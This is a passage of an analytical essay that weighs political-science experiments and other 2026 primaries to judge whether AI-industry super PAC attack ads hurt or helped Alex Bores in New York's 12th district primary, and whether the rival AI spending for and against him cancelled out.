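Researchers who study political advertising can choose at random who sees an ad, which gives them the comparison group that NY-12 lacked. Their results can't show how many votes Bores gained or lost because of the ads, but they make some explanations of his result more plausible than others. Most of the experiments involved presidential candidates, invented candidates or attacks by a rival, whereas Bores was attacked by a super PAC, which wasn't on the ballot.

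### What an attack does to its target

*The Effects of Negative Political Campaigns* (Lau, Sigelman and Rovner, 2007) combines 294 findings from 111 studies. It expresses each finding in standard deviations to compare studies that used different scales.

Attacks made people like the target slightly less, by an average of 0.14 standard deviations after corrections for sampling and measurement error. If ratings follow a bell curve, then about 54 times in 100, a randomly chosen person who didn't see an attack would like the target more than a randomly chosen person who did.

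People also liked the attacker less, by 0.21 standard deviations, and the average effect on votes was close to zero. Only 12 of the 43 findings on votes favored the attacker. A candidate who attacks a rival becomes less popular himself, but Think Big was not a candidate and had no votes to lose. The drop in liking for the target is therefore a better guide to this race than the near-zero effect on votes.

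Political scientists usually use "backlash" to mean that an attack makes the attacker less popular. Bores's allies claimed that the attacks won him votes, which is a separate effect, and a study can find the first without finding the second.

Lau and colleagues also found that people remembered negative ads better than positive ones and learned slightly more from negative campaigns, which fits the idea that the attacks made Bores better known. Across 57 findings on turnout, the average effect was about zero, so the attacks probably didn't keep many of his younger supporters at home.

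Coppock, Hill and Vavreck later ran a larger and more uniform set of experiments, reported in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (2020). They tested 49 ads from the 2016 presidential campaign on 34,000 people. In each of 29 weeks, they randomly assigned people to watch campaign ads or a car insurance ad, then asked what they thought of the candidates.

The average ad moved opinion of a candidate by 0.049 points on a five-point scale, in the intended direction. It moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 1.4 points, so the true average could be zero or as high as about two points. Two points would have been enough to decide NY-12 if the votes Bores lost had gone to Lasher.

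Attack ads and positive ads had similar effects on opinion, and so did ads from campaigns and outside groups. The estimates for votes differed more, though chance could explain each difference. According to the study's *Errata*, attack ads moved votes 2.8 points more than positive ads did, and ads from outside groups moved them 2.3 points less than campaign ads did.

These results probably understate what ads could do to Bores, because nearly everyone already had an opinion of Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton. In addition, participants saw one or two ads only once, while Manhattan voters could see the attacks for months.

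Experiments with invented candidates have the opposite problem. In *Examining the Effect of Disclaimer Options on the Effectiveness of Group Advertising* (2016), Dowling, Fowler and colleagues showed 2,020 online participants an ad attacking a fictional state senator, Mike Erickson. His rating fell by more than one point on a five-point scale, over 20 times the average effect in the presidential experiments. Participants knew Erickson only from a short description and rated him again right after the ad, so almost any accusation could change their minds.

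Bores was somewhere between Clinton and Erickson in how well voters knew him. Voters who couldn't yet rate him in March had little to weigh against an ad about Palantir. By June many more of them knew who he was, so another attack would probably have changed fewer minds.

Both kinds of experiment measured opinions. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) measured votes by randomizing a digital ad campaign and comparing the Democratic vote share across precincts. The ads were shown more than 1.1 million times and had only a small effect on the vote. The study covered general elections, in which most voters already favor a party.

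### How long the effect lasts

The best-known test of how long the effects of ads last took place in Texas in 2006. *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads* (Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment in which the researchers controlled about $2 million in television and radio advertising for the incumbent governor. They randomly chose when the ads would start in each media market and how many would run, and tracked opinion with telephone polls.

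The television ads in the experiment had "strong but short-lived effects on voting preferences," according to *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*, a summary by J-PAL, a research center that specializes in randomized trials. The effect was gone by the following week. *Estimating the persuasive effects of advertising in presidential primary elections* (Bird and Peress, 2025) cites this experiment and a later study as evidence that most of an ad's effect fades within two weeks.

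If the attacks on Bores faded anything like that fast, the winter ads changed very few votes directly. Think Big's mid-February purchase came about 18 weeks before the primary. Even if an ad's effect halved only every four weeks, about 4 percent of it would have been left on 23 June:

0.5^(18.4 / 4) ≈ 0.04

The same arithmetic applies to a backlash that is only a voter's annoyance at an ad. But some consequences of the attacks could outlast the ads. Our Revolution's endorsement was still in force in June, and Bores could spend a donation months after an angry donor made it. Name recognition may also last longer than persuasion, since a voter can forget an accusation and still remember the name. So the winter attacks could have hurt Bores briefly but helped him in the long run, which is roughly what Mowshowitz believed about the announcement that Bores was a target.

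In June, Think Big spent about $2.3 million on attacks in the days just before early voting began, and Public First spent most of its money later. If the ads ran around the dates in the filings, the first people to vote had just seen the heaviest attacks and only part of the reply. But those voters were older and already leaned toward Lasher, so his strong early vote doesn't prove that the attacks worked.

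The Texas ads were positive ads for a sitting governor, aired months before a general election. The effects of attack ads could fade more slowly because people remember attacks better, although they may remember an attack without believing it.

### Whether primaries are different

Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, concluded that the best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on people's choices in a general election is zero. The average effect was zero both in 40 earlier field experiments and in nine they ran themselves.

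The researchers didn't extend this conclusion to primaries. Party labels settle most people's choice in a general election, but every candidate in a primary has the same label. HuffPost's *Traditional Campaign Tactics Are Basically A Waste Of Time, New Study Concludes* reported their view that voters are easier to persuade in primaries and ballot-measure fights. The NY-12 primary fits that description unusually well because Bores and Lasher barely disagreed on policy.

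The evidence from television ads doesn't clearly support the distinction between primaries and general elections. Coppock and colleagues tested ads during both stages of the 2016 campaign, and those tested during the primaries moved opinion 0.123 points less than those tested later. The difference falls just short of statistical significance, but if the party-label argument were right, the ads tested during the primaries should have moved opinion more. The study didn't directly measure primary votes, because its voting question was about November even when asked in the spring.

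Bird and Peress studied presidential primaries from 2000 to 2016, using more than 800,000 survey interviews. Their method relies on television markets that cross state lines. A candidate who advertises in a state that is about to vote also reaches viewers next door, whose own primary may be a month or more away. Since the candidate wasn't trying to reach those viewers, the number of ads they saw is only weakly related to the candidate's existing support among them.

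The researchers measured advertising in units, each enough for everyone in a market to see an ad ten times. In an evenly matched two-candidate race, one unit of positive advertising gained a candidate 1.7 to 3.0 points, and one unit of negative advertising gained 0.4 to 4.1 points. They judged this somewhat weaker than the effect the most comparable study had found in general elections.

So advertising in a primary can move votes, but not enough to make a hopeless candidate win or a strong one lose. Presidential primaries get far more news coverage than most House races, but the NY-12 primary did too.

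### How a target can gain from an attack

Bird and Peress also offer the best statistical support for the idea that attacks can help their target. In the primaries they studied, candidates low in the polls usually gained votes when attacked, and only those high in the polls lost votes.

Their explanation is that voters in a crowded primary don't want to waste their votes on someone who can't win, and an attack suggests that somebody sees the target as a threat. In surveys from 2000 and 2004, people who saw more attacks on a weak candidate tended to rate his chances of winning higher.

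In their model, an attack raises the appeal of both the sponsor and the target. Call these gains *S* and *T*. For a small amount of advertising, the target's share of the vote rises if

*T* > *a* × *S*

where *a* is the sponsor's share of the votes that don't go to the target. Bird and Peress estimate that *S* is larger than *T*. A target therefore loses votes when a strong rival attacks, because the rival gains so many. He gains votes when the attack comes from someone weak.

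The model shouldn't be applied literally to Think Big, which wasn't on the ballot and so had a vote share of zero. It would imply that every Think Big attack on Bores won him votes, even in June. The estimate of *T* comes mostly from attacks by rival candidates, who have a reason to attack whoever threatens them. Think Big chose Bores because of a law he sponsored, at a time when he was hardly a threat to anyone. Its attacks are therefore weaker evidence about his chances, unless voters read the news coverage and concluded that powerful people feared him.

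Another assumption of the model is that the ads raise only the sponsor's appeal. If the Palantir ads made Lasher look better by comparison, he could have taken the sponsor's place in the formula, and he had many votes.

The effect is more plausible in February than in June, when Bores was already a front-runner and another attack could hardly convince people that he was a serious candidate. Such a gain would count as a backlash, since the attacks would have caused it, but it would not come from anger at AI billionaires and could happen even if no voter knew who had paid for the attacks.

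### Who gains when two others fight

An attack can also help a candidate who has no part in it. *Positive Spillovers from Negative Campaigning* (Galasso, Nannicini and Nunnari, 2023) tested this during a mayoral election in Cava de' Tirreni, a town of about 55,000 people in southern Italy. Volunteers for one challenger went door to door with a positive message in 18 randomly chosen precincts and with criticism of the incumbent mayor in another 18. They did not visit a further 19 precincts.

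The other main challenger did 3.7 points better in the precincts where voters heard the criticism than in those where they heard the positive message. With only 36 precincts, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to seven points. The attacker and the incumbent mayor both did slightly worse, but by too little to rule out chance. The attacker finished a distant third, so some voters who turned against the mayor may have picked the other challenger because he had a better chance of winning.

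To remove that complication, the researchers used a fictional election. About 1,500 Italians watched videos of three candidates with similar backgrounds and no party, and about 1,450 others watched a version with only two candidates. In some videos a challenger talked about his own plans, and in others he attacked the mayor in either a calm or an aggressive tone.

| Candidate | No attack | Calm attack | Aggressive attack |
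|---|---|---|---|
| Three-candidate race: attacker | 29% | 17% | 15% |
| Three-candidate race: target | 35% | 30% | 31% |
| Three-candidate race: uninvolved candidate | 36% | 53% | 54% |
| Two-candidate race: attacker | 54% | 46% | 32.5% |
| Two-candidate race: target | 46% | 54% | 67.5% |

In the two-candidate race, the attack raised the target's vote by eight points when the challenger was calm and by more than 21 when he was aggressive. This is a large backlash of the kind Bores's allies described, but it happened because people turned against the attacker and had only one other candidate to choose. When there was a third candidate, they chose that candidate instead, and the target gained nothing.

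The uninvolved candidate in the experiment gained 17 points from a calm attack, but about 12 of those points matched the attacker's losses. Only about five matched the target's losses, which were small enough to be due to chance. NY-12 had no attacking candidate for voters to abandon, so Lasher could gain only from voters who left Bores, and he had to share them with Schlossberg, Conway and Schwalbe.

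Lasher was also involved in the fight. He attacked Bores over Anthropic's money in the June debate, and some of the groups supporting Bores attacked other candidates. Schwalbe was closer to being an uninvolved candidate, since the super PACs left her alone, and she gained support late. She finished with 7 percent, so if voters were looking for someone outside the fight, few chose her.

The Italian results suggest one way the attacks could have helped Bores. Voters who blamed Lasher for Think Big's ads might have punished him by voting for Bores, but they would have had to connect the ads with a candidate who hadn't paid for them.

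### What happens when voters learn who paid

In three experiments for *Attacks without consequence* (2015), Dowling and Wichowsky showed people the same attack ad and changed only the sponsor. A candidate did better when a party, and especially an outside group, ran the ad for him than when he ran it himself. They found that the likeliest reason was that many voters don't link a group's ad to the candidate it helps. Lasher faced even less risk of backlash than the candidates in those experiments, because Think Big's public dispute with Bores was about AI.

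A group's reputation can still hurt it, and the claim of a backlash in NY-12 depends mostly on that. Several experiments have tested what happens when people learn who a group's donors are, but the results are easy to misread because naming donors can weaken an attack without making it backfire. In an invented example, 35 of 100 voters support a candidate. An attack by an unknown group reduces that to 30, and the same attack with its donors named reduces it to 33. The candidate loses three fewer votes when the donors are named, but he still loses two. The attack would have backfired only if his support had risen above 35.

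The research shows that disclosing donors can weaken an attack ad, but it doesn't show that the ad backfires. For *Does It Matter Who's Behind the Curtain* (2013), Dowling and Wichowsky used a real super PAC ad from Missouri's 2010 Senate race that attacked the Democrat, Robin Carnahan. People supported Carnahan more after seeing information about the group's donors. But all 1,213 participants had watched the ad, according to Raw Story's *Disclosing donors hurts political attack ads but keeping them secret hurts worse* (2013), so that comparison can't show whether she was better off than she would have been without it.

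How people learned about the donors also mattered. A list of the top five donors, with amounts, weakened the ad, while a news article naming them had no apparent effect. This counts somewhat against the idea that press coverage produced a backlash in Manhattan, since many voters would have learned about Leading the Future from the news. However, an article saying that the ad's sponsor kept its donors secret weakened the ad more than the list did.

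Ridout, Franz and Fowler (2015) found in *Sponsorship, Disclosure, and Donors* that an attack ad from an unknown group worked better than one from a candidate until people learned who the group's donors were, after which the two worked equally well. After disclosure, an ad from a group with small donors worked no better than one from a group with large donors. If voters objected to rich people's money as such, the ad from the group with small donors should have worked better.

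The Erickson experiment comes closest to distinguishing an attack that does less harm from one that backfires, because participants rated Erickson before and after the ad. Some versions ended with a list of donors who had given between $1.1 million and $3 million each. Erickson's rating fell somewhat less among participants who saw the list, but the difference could be due to chance. His rating still fell by more than a point in that group, so naming the donors did not come close to making the attack help him. Dowling and colleagues also found that a line saying the group "does not disclose the identity of its donors" made little difference, unlike the article about secrecy in the Missouri experiment. They thought the line might be too subtle for most viewers to notice.

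Bores's supporters replied with a robot ad about Trump's megadonors, which was much harder to miss than a line of text at the end of an ad. Voters could hear its message repeatedly, and it gave them a reason to vote for Bores, which a neutral list of donors does not. If the ad worked, some of the credit belongs to the people who paid for it.

The donors also differed. Erickson's attackers had invented names, such as "Ted Clayton" and "Telanova Technologies," that no one would recognize. Committed Democrats in Manhattan had strong feelings about Trump, and they could have taken his donors' opposition to Bores as a sign that Bores was on their side. That makes a true backlash more plausible in NY-12 than in these experiments. But those voters were also hearing that Anthropic and a cryptocurrency billionaire were paying for Bores's ads, and none of the experiments gave people unwelcome news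 about the donors on both sides.

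## Other races with heavy outside spending

In several other primaries, some involving the same AI networks, voters heard unwelcome news about the donors on both sides. Those races had no randomly chosen comparison group either, so we can't use them to measure how the attacks affected Bores. But if attacks by rich outsiders regularly helped their targets, other candidates should have benefited too.

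### Texas, North Carolina and Illinois

The networks' first big primaries of 2026 were in Texas and North Carolina in early March. American Mission, Leading the Future's Republican arm, spent $747,550 supporting Chris Gober and $511,025 supporting Jessica Steinmann for open House seats in Texas. It also spent $509,067 on Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina. All three won. Transformer noted that Gober and Steinmann were never in close races, since both got more than half the vote, which Texas requires to avoid a runoff. Buckhout won by five points.

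American Mission paid for nearly half of the advertising for Gober. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the group's ad called him a "MAGA warrior" and didn't explicitly mention AI. Trump had endorsed both Texans. Supportive ads for favorites in Republican primaries are poor evidence of how $8 million in attacks would affect a Democrat in Manhattan.

Public First chose closer contests, and its three Texas candidates all went to runoffs. One of them, former Dallas congressman Colin Allred, beat his successor, Representative Julie Johnson, after Jobs and Democracy PAC spent almost $400,000 on him, according to a later report in The Texas Tribune (2026).

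The network's North Carolina race is a better comparison with NY-12. Representative Valerie Foushee beat Nida Allam, a county commissioner, by about 1,200 votes in a safe Democratic district, or 49.18 percent to 48.22 in the unofficial count in Carolina Journal. Jobs and Democracy PAC spent about $1.6 million on Foushee, nearly three times what her campaign had raised by mid-February, according to NOTUS's *Rep. Valerie Foushee Defeats a Primary Challenge From the Left*. Another PAC added $600,000. Fox News' *Nida Allam launches Democratic primary challenge against Rep. Valerie Foushee* reported that Allam had nearly $2 million in support from progressive groups, so the two candidates were about as evenly matched in outside money as Bores and Lasher.

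Allam attacked Foushee over the AI money, much as Bores's rivals later attacked him. An Allam ad quoted by The Intercept (2026) tied Foushee to "the same AI corporation who powered Trump's attacks on Iran." The US military had used Anthropic's model Claude in those strikes.

With a margin that small, $1.6 million could easily have saved Foushee's seat. The criticism could also have lost her votes, since she had beaten Allam far more easily in 2022. But the pro-Israel lobbying group AIPAC, also a controversial backer, spent almost $2.5 million on the 2022 race. Complaints about her donors therefore can't fully explain why the rematch was closer. Foushee's race also differed from Bores's because she was an incumbent backed by her state's governor, while he was a newcomer running against his governor's choice.

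Two weeks later, the AI networks opposed each other in Illinois's 2nd district. Brown (2026) reported in *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois’s Democratic primaries* that Think Big supported Jesse Jackson Jr. and Jobs and Democracy PAC spent about $1 million attacking him. Jackson, who like Bores had AI money both for and against him, lost. Kovacevich overlooked this race when he told Rogelberg that NY-12 was the only one so far in which both sides had battled.

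Jackson may have lost for reasons other than the attacks. Weigel (2026), in *Big-spending Democratic PACs see mixed results in Illinois*, wrote that voters hadn't forgiven him for a 2013 campaign finance conviction. An AIPAC-linked group also spent nearly $4.4 million supporting the winner, Donna Miller, according to IPM Newsroom's *Super PAC scorecard*.

### Why high win rates say little

By early July, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future supported had won their primaries, two were still waiting for theirs, and Jackson had lost. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) also found that Public First had backed candidates in 11 races and that only Bores had lost.

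Those records would look almost as good if the ads had done nothing. In most races, AI super PACs support incumbents, who usually win. When Leading the Future supports newcomers, it often picks someone who is already ahead. For example, it stayed out of the first round in one Texas district, where Tom Sell got 40 percent of the vote, more than double any opponent's share. It then spent $579,000 supporting him in the runoff.

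Fairshake, the crypto super PAC on which Leading the Future modeled itself, shows how this raises a win rate. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, counted 74 wins in the 74 races of 2026 in which Fairshake's candidate was the favorite, and 10 wins in the 18 that were competitive. Together, they give a success rate of:

(74 + 10) / (74 + 18) ≈ 91 percent

Fairshake would have had an 80 percent win rate even if it had lost every competitive race. Its record is much worse measured in dollars, because about half of the $154.5 million it spent supported losing candidates.

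Leading the Future's win rate is also limited as evidence about Bores because it comes almost entirely from supporting candidates. Bores is the only candidate CNBC lists it as opposing. Apart from its attacks on him, the network spent roughly $16 million on primaries through June, or about $570,000 for each of its 28 candidates. Its other races therefore don't show what a long attack campaign costing 14 times as much could achieve.

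Neither network made a comparable effort in another race. They spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million on Bores, and by late October only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Campaign finance observers told Sledge that the groups had realized how unpopular AI had become. That may be right, but voters' anger was largely about data centers and jobs, and that anger doesn't show how NY-12 Democrats had reacted to ads about Palantir.

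AI super PACs' largest effort in a competitive general election also failed. Two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Andrews had turned Graham's position on AI into a liability, as Bores hoped to do with his attackers. But most Republicans whom AI groups supported in close races lost that night, so Graham might have lost even without the nickname or the money.

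### Other candidates who came under attack

Juliana Stratton's campaign for the Democratic Senate nomination in Illinois is the closest financial match to NY-12. Fairshake spent about $10 million against her. A super PAC created to support her raised about $12 million, including $5 million from Governor JB Pritzker, and she won. Weigel judged that Pritzker's money was decisive.

Stratton's win shows that a candidate can survive an industry's attacks if allies pay for a response. But she was Pritzker's lieutenant governor, he appeared in her most memorable ad, and his money came with an endorsement that Illinois Democrats understood. Bores's rivals, by contrast, could attack him over the money spent to support him.

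Several other candidates targeted by outside spending tried to make that money the main issue in their primaries, but this worked for only some of them, according to Axios' *How AI, crypto and AIPAC are ending political careers* (2026).

| Candidate attacked in 2026 | Spending against the candidate | Result | Main difference from NY-12 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jesse Jackson Jr., Illinois 2nd | Jobs and Democracy PAC, about $1 million | Lost | Past conviction | Brown |
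| Juliana Stratton, Illinois Senate | Fairshake, about $10 million | Won | Statewide race; governor's support | IPM Newsroom |
| La Shawn Ford, Illinois 7th | Fairshake, $2.5 million | Won | Pro-Israel group spent heavily for a rival | IPM Newsroom |
| Daniel Biss, Illinois 9th | AIPAC-linked group, $5.8 million, partly in support of a rival | Won | Attackers had their own candidate | IPM Newsroom |
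| Al Green, Texas 18th | Crypto super PAC, nearly $5 million | Lost | Two sitting members of Congress | Axios |
| Thomas Massie, Kentucky 4th | Pro-Israel groups, nearly $8 million | Lost | Republican primary | Axios |

Like Bores, Ford had supported state laws regulating AI and crypto. Biss's race is the best example of the backlash Bores's allies described. According to Weigel, Biss badly damaged Laura Fine, whom AIPAC's groups supported, by telling voters in a very liberal district that she took money from Trump donors. Bores's supporters also talked about Trump donors, but those donors were not supporting Lasher.

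Massie faced nearly as much attack spending as Bores and, like him, campaigned against its funders. He lost, though Axios found that such money carries less stigma among Republicans. Representative Marc Veasey, a Texas Democrat, doubted that the stigma moves many voters in either party. He told Axios that politicians "like the romanticism" of the idea.

### Malinowski's loss and Mejia's win

Attack ads can backfire on their sponsor without helping the candidate they target. AIPAC's super PAC, United Democracy Project, paid for ads against Tom Malinowski in the February 2026 Democratic primary for a special House election in New Jersey's 11th district. Malinowski, a former congressman, called himself pro-Israel but would not support military aid unconditionally. Analilia Mejia, who had accused Israel of genocide, won the nomination and then the seat. By late May, the super PAC had spent $11.6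 million on several races, including Malinowski's and Massie's.

This was a bad result for AIPAC, and the ads may have contributed to it. But Malinowski lost, so his race doesn't support the claim that attacks won Bores votes. It more closely resembles the Italian experiments, in which a third candidate gained. If something similar happened in Manhattan, the ads took votes from Bores, and the industry ended up with Lasher, who also supports AI regulation.

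It isn't certain that the ads elected Mejia. Bloomberg Government's *New Jersey Progressive Mejia Scores Upset Democratic Primary Win* lists Bernie Sanders, Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and the Working Families Party among her supporters, and she made the power of money in politics a campaign theme. She could present herself as an alternative to big donors, while Lasher, who had $10 million from Bloomberg behind him, could do so only on the issue of AI.

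### Carrick Flynn's unwelcome help

Carrick Flynn's 2022 campaign in Oregon shows that a candidate can lose despite heavy outside support. Flynn, who had never held office, campaigned on preventing pandemics in the Democratic primary for the new 6th district. A super PAC funded by the crypto billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried paid for most of the $12.3 million in outside support he received. Andrea Salinas, a state legislator, had $1.7 million and won with about twice as many votes as Flynn, who finished second of nine.

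The spending itself became an issue. Ads for Flynn sometimes ran three times in an hour of television, and his opponents and a local news outlet portrayed him as a tool of the crypto industry. His limited ties to Oregon made this hard to rebut. He had moved back only in 2020, had voted in two of the previous 30 elections, and got about 2.5 percent of his itemized donations from inside the state, compared with 80 percent for Salinas.

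Bores faced similar complaints about wealthy outsiders, and he too had raised most of his money elsewhere. But unlike Flynn, he was a sitting assemblyman who had gotten a law passed. That difference seems to matter. In 2022, Bankman-Fried also backed at least five other candidates with $1 million to $2 million each. Opponents made the same complaint about several of them, but they had more political experience than Flynn, and several won or were well placed to win.

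Flynn's defeat does not show that the money hurt him on balance. Without it, few Oregon voters would have heard of him, and he might have finished well below second. The ads could have won him more votes than the criticism cost him. The same could be true of the counter-spending for Bores, although his supporters could justify their spending more easily because they were partly answering attacks, and Bores, unlike Flynn, was already well known by the time most of their money arrived.

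### Fairshake's reputation

Leading the Future's founders had reason to expect attacks to work. In 2024 Fairshake opposed Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who lost. Fairshake said almost immediately that "thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate," and later advertised a 91 percent win rate for that year. Congress then passed a major bill on stablecoins, digital currencies meant to hold a steady value.

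Fairshake's effect on the vote is much less clear. Trump carried Ohio on the same day, so a Democratic senator there was in trouble with or without crypto ads. In 2026 Brown ran for Ohio's other Senate seat and won, even though the crypto industry spent $64 million to keep him out. That makes it hard to treat his 2024 defeat as proof that the ads worked, though it doesn't prove they failed, because the political climate had changed.

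Both of those races were general elections. Crypto super PACs did better in the 2026 primaries. White found that about 64 percent of the money they spent in competitive primaries and runoffs, $30.8 million of $48.5 million, backed winners. This could mean that primary voters are easier to persuade, or that the super PACs are fairly good at guessing who will win.

### How groups choose their races

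Spenders don't pick races at random, so counting how many of their targets won or lost can be misleading. If a group attacks weak candidates, many of them will lose even if its ads have no effect. If it attacks only candidates who are close to winning, many will win even if its ads work well. Leading the Future chose Bores because of his law rather than his chances of winning, so his race doesn't clearly match either case.

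There are also so few cases that a few thousand votes in one or two districts could change the apparent pattern. But they do show that neither attack ads nor denouncing the donors guarantees a result, since Stratton won despite $10 million in attacks and Massie denounced the donors and still lost.

Unlike Bores, the three targets in the table who won also each faced a rival helped by the same attackers or by another unpopular outside group, so voters who resented the money could vote against the candidate it was meant to help. Green and Massie faced such rivals and still lost, so having one was not enough to win. In NY-12, Leading the Future had no candidate of its own, and Lasher said at the June debate that he was "not backed by any of the big AI companies," NOTUS reported.

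## Whether the rival AI spending cancelled out

Lasher looked like the favorite before the AI groups spent anything, and he still won after they had spent $27 million. The two sides' money may have cancelled out, which would fit The Verge's description of the fight as a draw. That could mean either that the attacks lost Bores many votes and his supporters' spending won about as many back, or that neither side's spending changed many votes.

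The two sides' AI spending may have had large effects that cancelled out, or neither side may have moved many votes. In both cases, Bores would have finished about where he would have without any AI money. The two explanations differ only in what would have happened if one side had stayed out. If large effects cancelled out, Bores might have won had his supporters spent the same amount and nobody attacked him, and he would have lost heavily had only his opponents spent. If neither side moved many votes, he would have lost by about four points regardless of who spent.

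If both sides' spending had large effects, they would have to be nearly equal to cancel out, which would seem like a coincidence. Experiments on attack ads mostly found small effects, which would leave little net change even if they were unequal. Still, a near balance between large effects is less surprising if each side was watching the other, because a group has the most reason to spend when its opponent seems to be gaining. The balance also needn't have been exact, since people would probably still have concluded that the spending cancelled out if Bores would have done two points better or worse without it.

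### Four effects on Bores's vote

The AI money could have changed Bores's share of the vote in four ways:

change in share = −*D* + *B* + *C* − *H*

*D* is the direct harm from the attacks, such as votes he lost over Palantir, and *B* is what he gained from the backlash to them. *C* is what he gained from the counter-spending and from the donations, endorsements and press coverage that came with it. *H* is the harm from looking like the candidate of Anthropic and a crypto billionaire. In the earlier notation, the effect of the attacks alone (*A*) is *B* − *D*, and the effect of all the support (*R* + *S*) is *C* − *H*.

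Shortly before the primary, Tom Smith, a Bores volunteer, described conversations with voters in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The conversations include examples of the three effects that are hardest to see in the vote count. A woman in Stuyvesant Town told a canvasser that she probably wouldn't vote for Bores because of his work at Palantir (*D*) and Anthropic's support for him (*H*). About half a dozen other voters came over to Bores within thirty seconds of hearing that one of Trump's biggest donors was paying for the attacks (*B*).

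Those half-dozen voters reacted as Bores's allies hoped, but only after a canvasser told them who was paying. Another woman showed Smith a full-page newspaper ad against Bores. She insisted it was an article even after he pointed to the line naming Leading the Future as the sponsor, so the ad couldn't turn her against the group for running it.

Smith wanted Bores to win, and people who stop to talk to a canvasser aren't typical voters. His stories are good evidence that each of these reactions happened, but not of how common they were.

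### Three ways to lose by four points

The numbers in this table are invented. They round Bores's real share to 35 percent and Lasher's to 39, and they keep Lasher at 39 throughout, as if Bores exchanged votes only with the other candidates and with people who stayed home. (Any votes he exchanged with Lasher would count twice in the margin.)

| Bores's share, in points | Attacks helped | Attacks hurt | Neither side did much |
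|---|---|---|---|
| With no AI money | 28 | 35 | 35 |
| Direct harm from attacks (*D*) | −2 | −6 | −0.5 |
| Backlash (*B*) | +5 | +1 | +0.5 |
| Gain from support (*C*) | +5 | +7 | +0.5 |
| Harm from his backers (*H*) | −1 | −2 | −0.5 |
| **Result** | **35** | **35** | **35** |
| If the attacks vanished and the support stayed | 32 | 40 | 35 |
| If the support vanished and the attacks stayed | 31 | 30 | 35 |

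The two right-hand columns show the two meanings of "cancelled out." Bores starts and finishes at 35 percent in both, but removing the attacks would make him the winner in only one of them and would have no effect in the other.

In this example, the attacks helped Bores only if he started much lower, at 28 percent. No published poll measured his support before the attacks.

In *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act* (2025), posted on LessWrong the day Bores entered the race, Eric Neyman guessed that Lasher would get 35 percent of the vote and Bores 25 percent. Bores beat that guess by ten points and Lasher by four, so something seems to have gone better for Bores than Neyman expected.

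That fits the first column best, but it is one person's guess, and Neyman said the uncertainty was huge. He gave 15 percent to Erik Bottcher, who later dropped out, leaving those votes to the other candidates. Neyman already expected the tech industry to spend millions against Bores, so he was not forecasting a race without AI money. Even if 25 percent was the right starting point, the gain could have come from the $19 million spent for Bores rather than from a backlash.

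### Whether the support would have come anyway

The table's last two rows remove one side's money and leave the other side's unchanged. But if Leading the Future had never attacked Bores, he might not have received some of his support.

Let *k* be the fraction of the support's net effect that Bores would have gotten without being attacked. His share in a race without attacks would then be:

share with no AI money + *k* × (*C* − *H*)

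In the column where the attacks hurt, Bores's share without them would have been 35 + 5*k* percent, where *k* is the fraction of the support that would have come anyway. He would have won with 40 percent if all of it had come, but lost with 36 percent if only a fifth had. The ads themselves lowered his share by five points in both cases, but the decision to attack him lowered it by only one point in the second. To pass Lasher's 39 percent, he would have needed more than four fifths of the support to come without the attacks.

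Leading the Future says the support for Bores would have come without its attacks. Vlasto said in *AI spending reshapes race to replace Jerry Nadler* that what Anthropic and its allies were doing for Bores "was anticipated long before Leading the Future even existed." If he is right, *k* is close to one and the attacks provoked little of that support.

The launch-day donations from people worried about AI safety support part of this claim. But Leading the Future already existed by then, and Neyman's post mentioned its $100 million. He donated partly because he thought a victory over that kind of opposition would encourage other legislators to sponsor AI safety bills. Some of the early support was thus a response to attacks that people expected.

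Kovacevich told Rogelberg that Leading the Future was a direct response to Anthropic's involvement in AI legislation, and that without it "I don't think any of this would have happened necessarily." That may explain why the network exists, but it doesn't show that anyone planned to spend $19 million on Bores.

Jobs and Democracy PAC gave the opposite account. Its spokesperson told The New Republic that it had entered the race because candidates who support AI guardrails "shouldn't have to stand alone against Big Tech." The spokesperson also said that Leading the Future's plan had clearly backfired, since a crowded primary had narrowed to a two-way race. The narrowing doesn't prove this, because the millions Jobs and Democracy PAC spent could also have contributed to it.

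Reporters with no stake in the dispute mostly described the support for Bores as a reaction to the attacks on him. Politico wrote that the decision to target Bores had set off a "financial backlash", and Brown and colleagues described another part of Silicon Valley coming to his aid. The timing fits that description, but it doesn't show how much money would have come without the attacks.

Jobs and Democracy PAC's spending in other races gives a rough idea of *k*. Its spending on Foushee in North Carolina and Allred in Texas came to about 8 percent and 2 percent of what AI safety groups spent on Bores. Bores could have expected more than either of them because he sponsored the RAISE Act, and the first million dollars probably wins more votes than the tenth. *k* could therefore be well above 8 percent, though a value above 80 percent would be surprising.

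On the table's numbers, the attacks could have lowered Bores's share by five points without changing the outcome, because he probably wouldn't have had enough support to win without them. This assumes he would have had 35 percent with no AI money. If he would have had 38 percent, he would have needed only a little over a point from support that the attacks hadn't provoked.

### More than twice the money

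AI safety groups spent about 2.4 times as much supporting Bores as Think Big spent opposing him. We can't conclude from this ratio that the support outweighed the attacks, because it compares only the amounts spent.

Advertising usually has diminishing returns. If the number of votes an ad campaign moves grew with the square root of its budget, 2.4 times the money would have only about 1.5 times the effect:

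√2.4 ≈ 1.5

The real relationship could be flatter still. Most of Public First's money also came late, when many people had already decided.

Some of the money for Bores paid for responses to the attacks, such as the ad about Trump's megadonors. If that ad worked, it may have done more to reduce the harm from Think Big's ads than to win new supporters. Because more spending made the "bought and sold" charge more believable, an extra million dollars could have increased both *C* and *H* and left Bores no better off.

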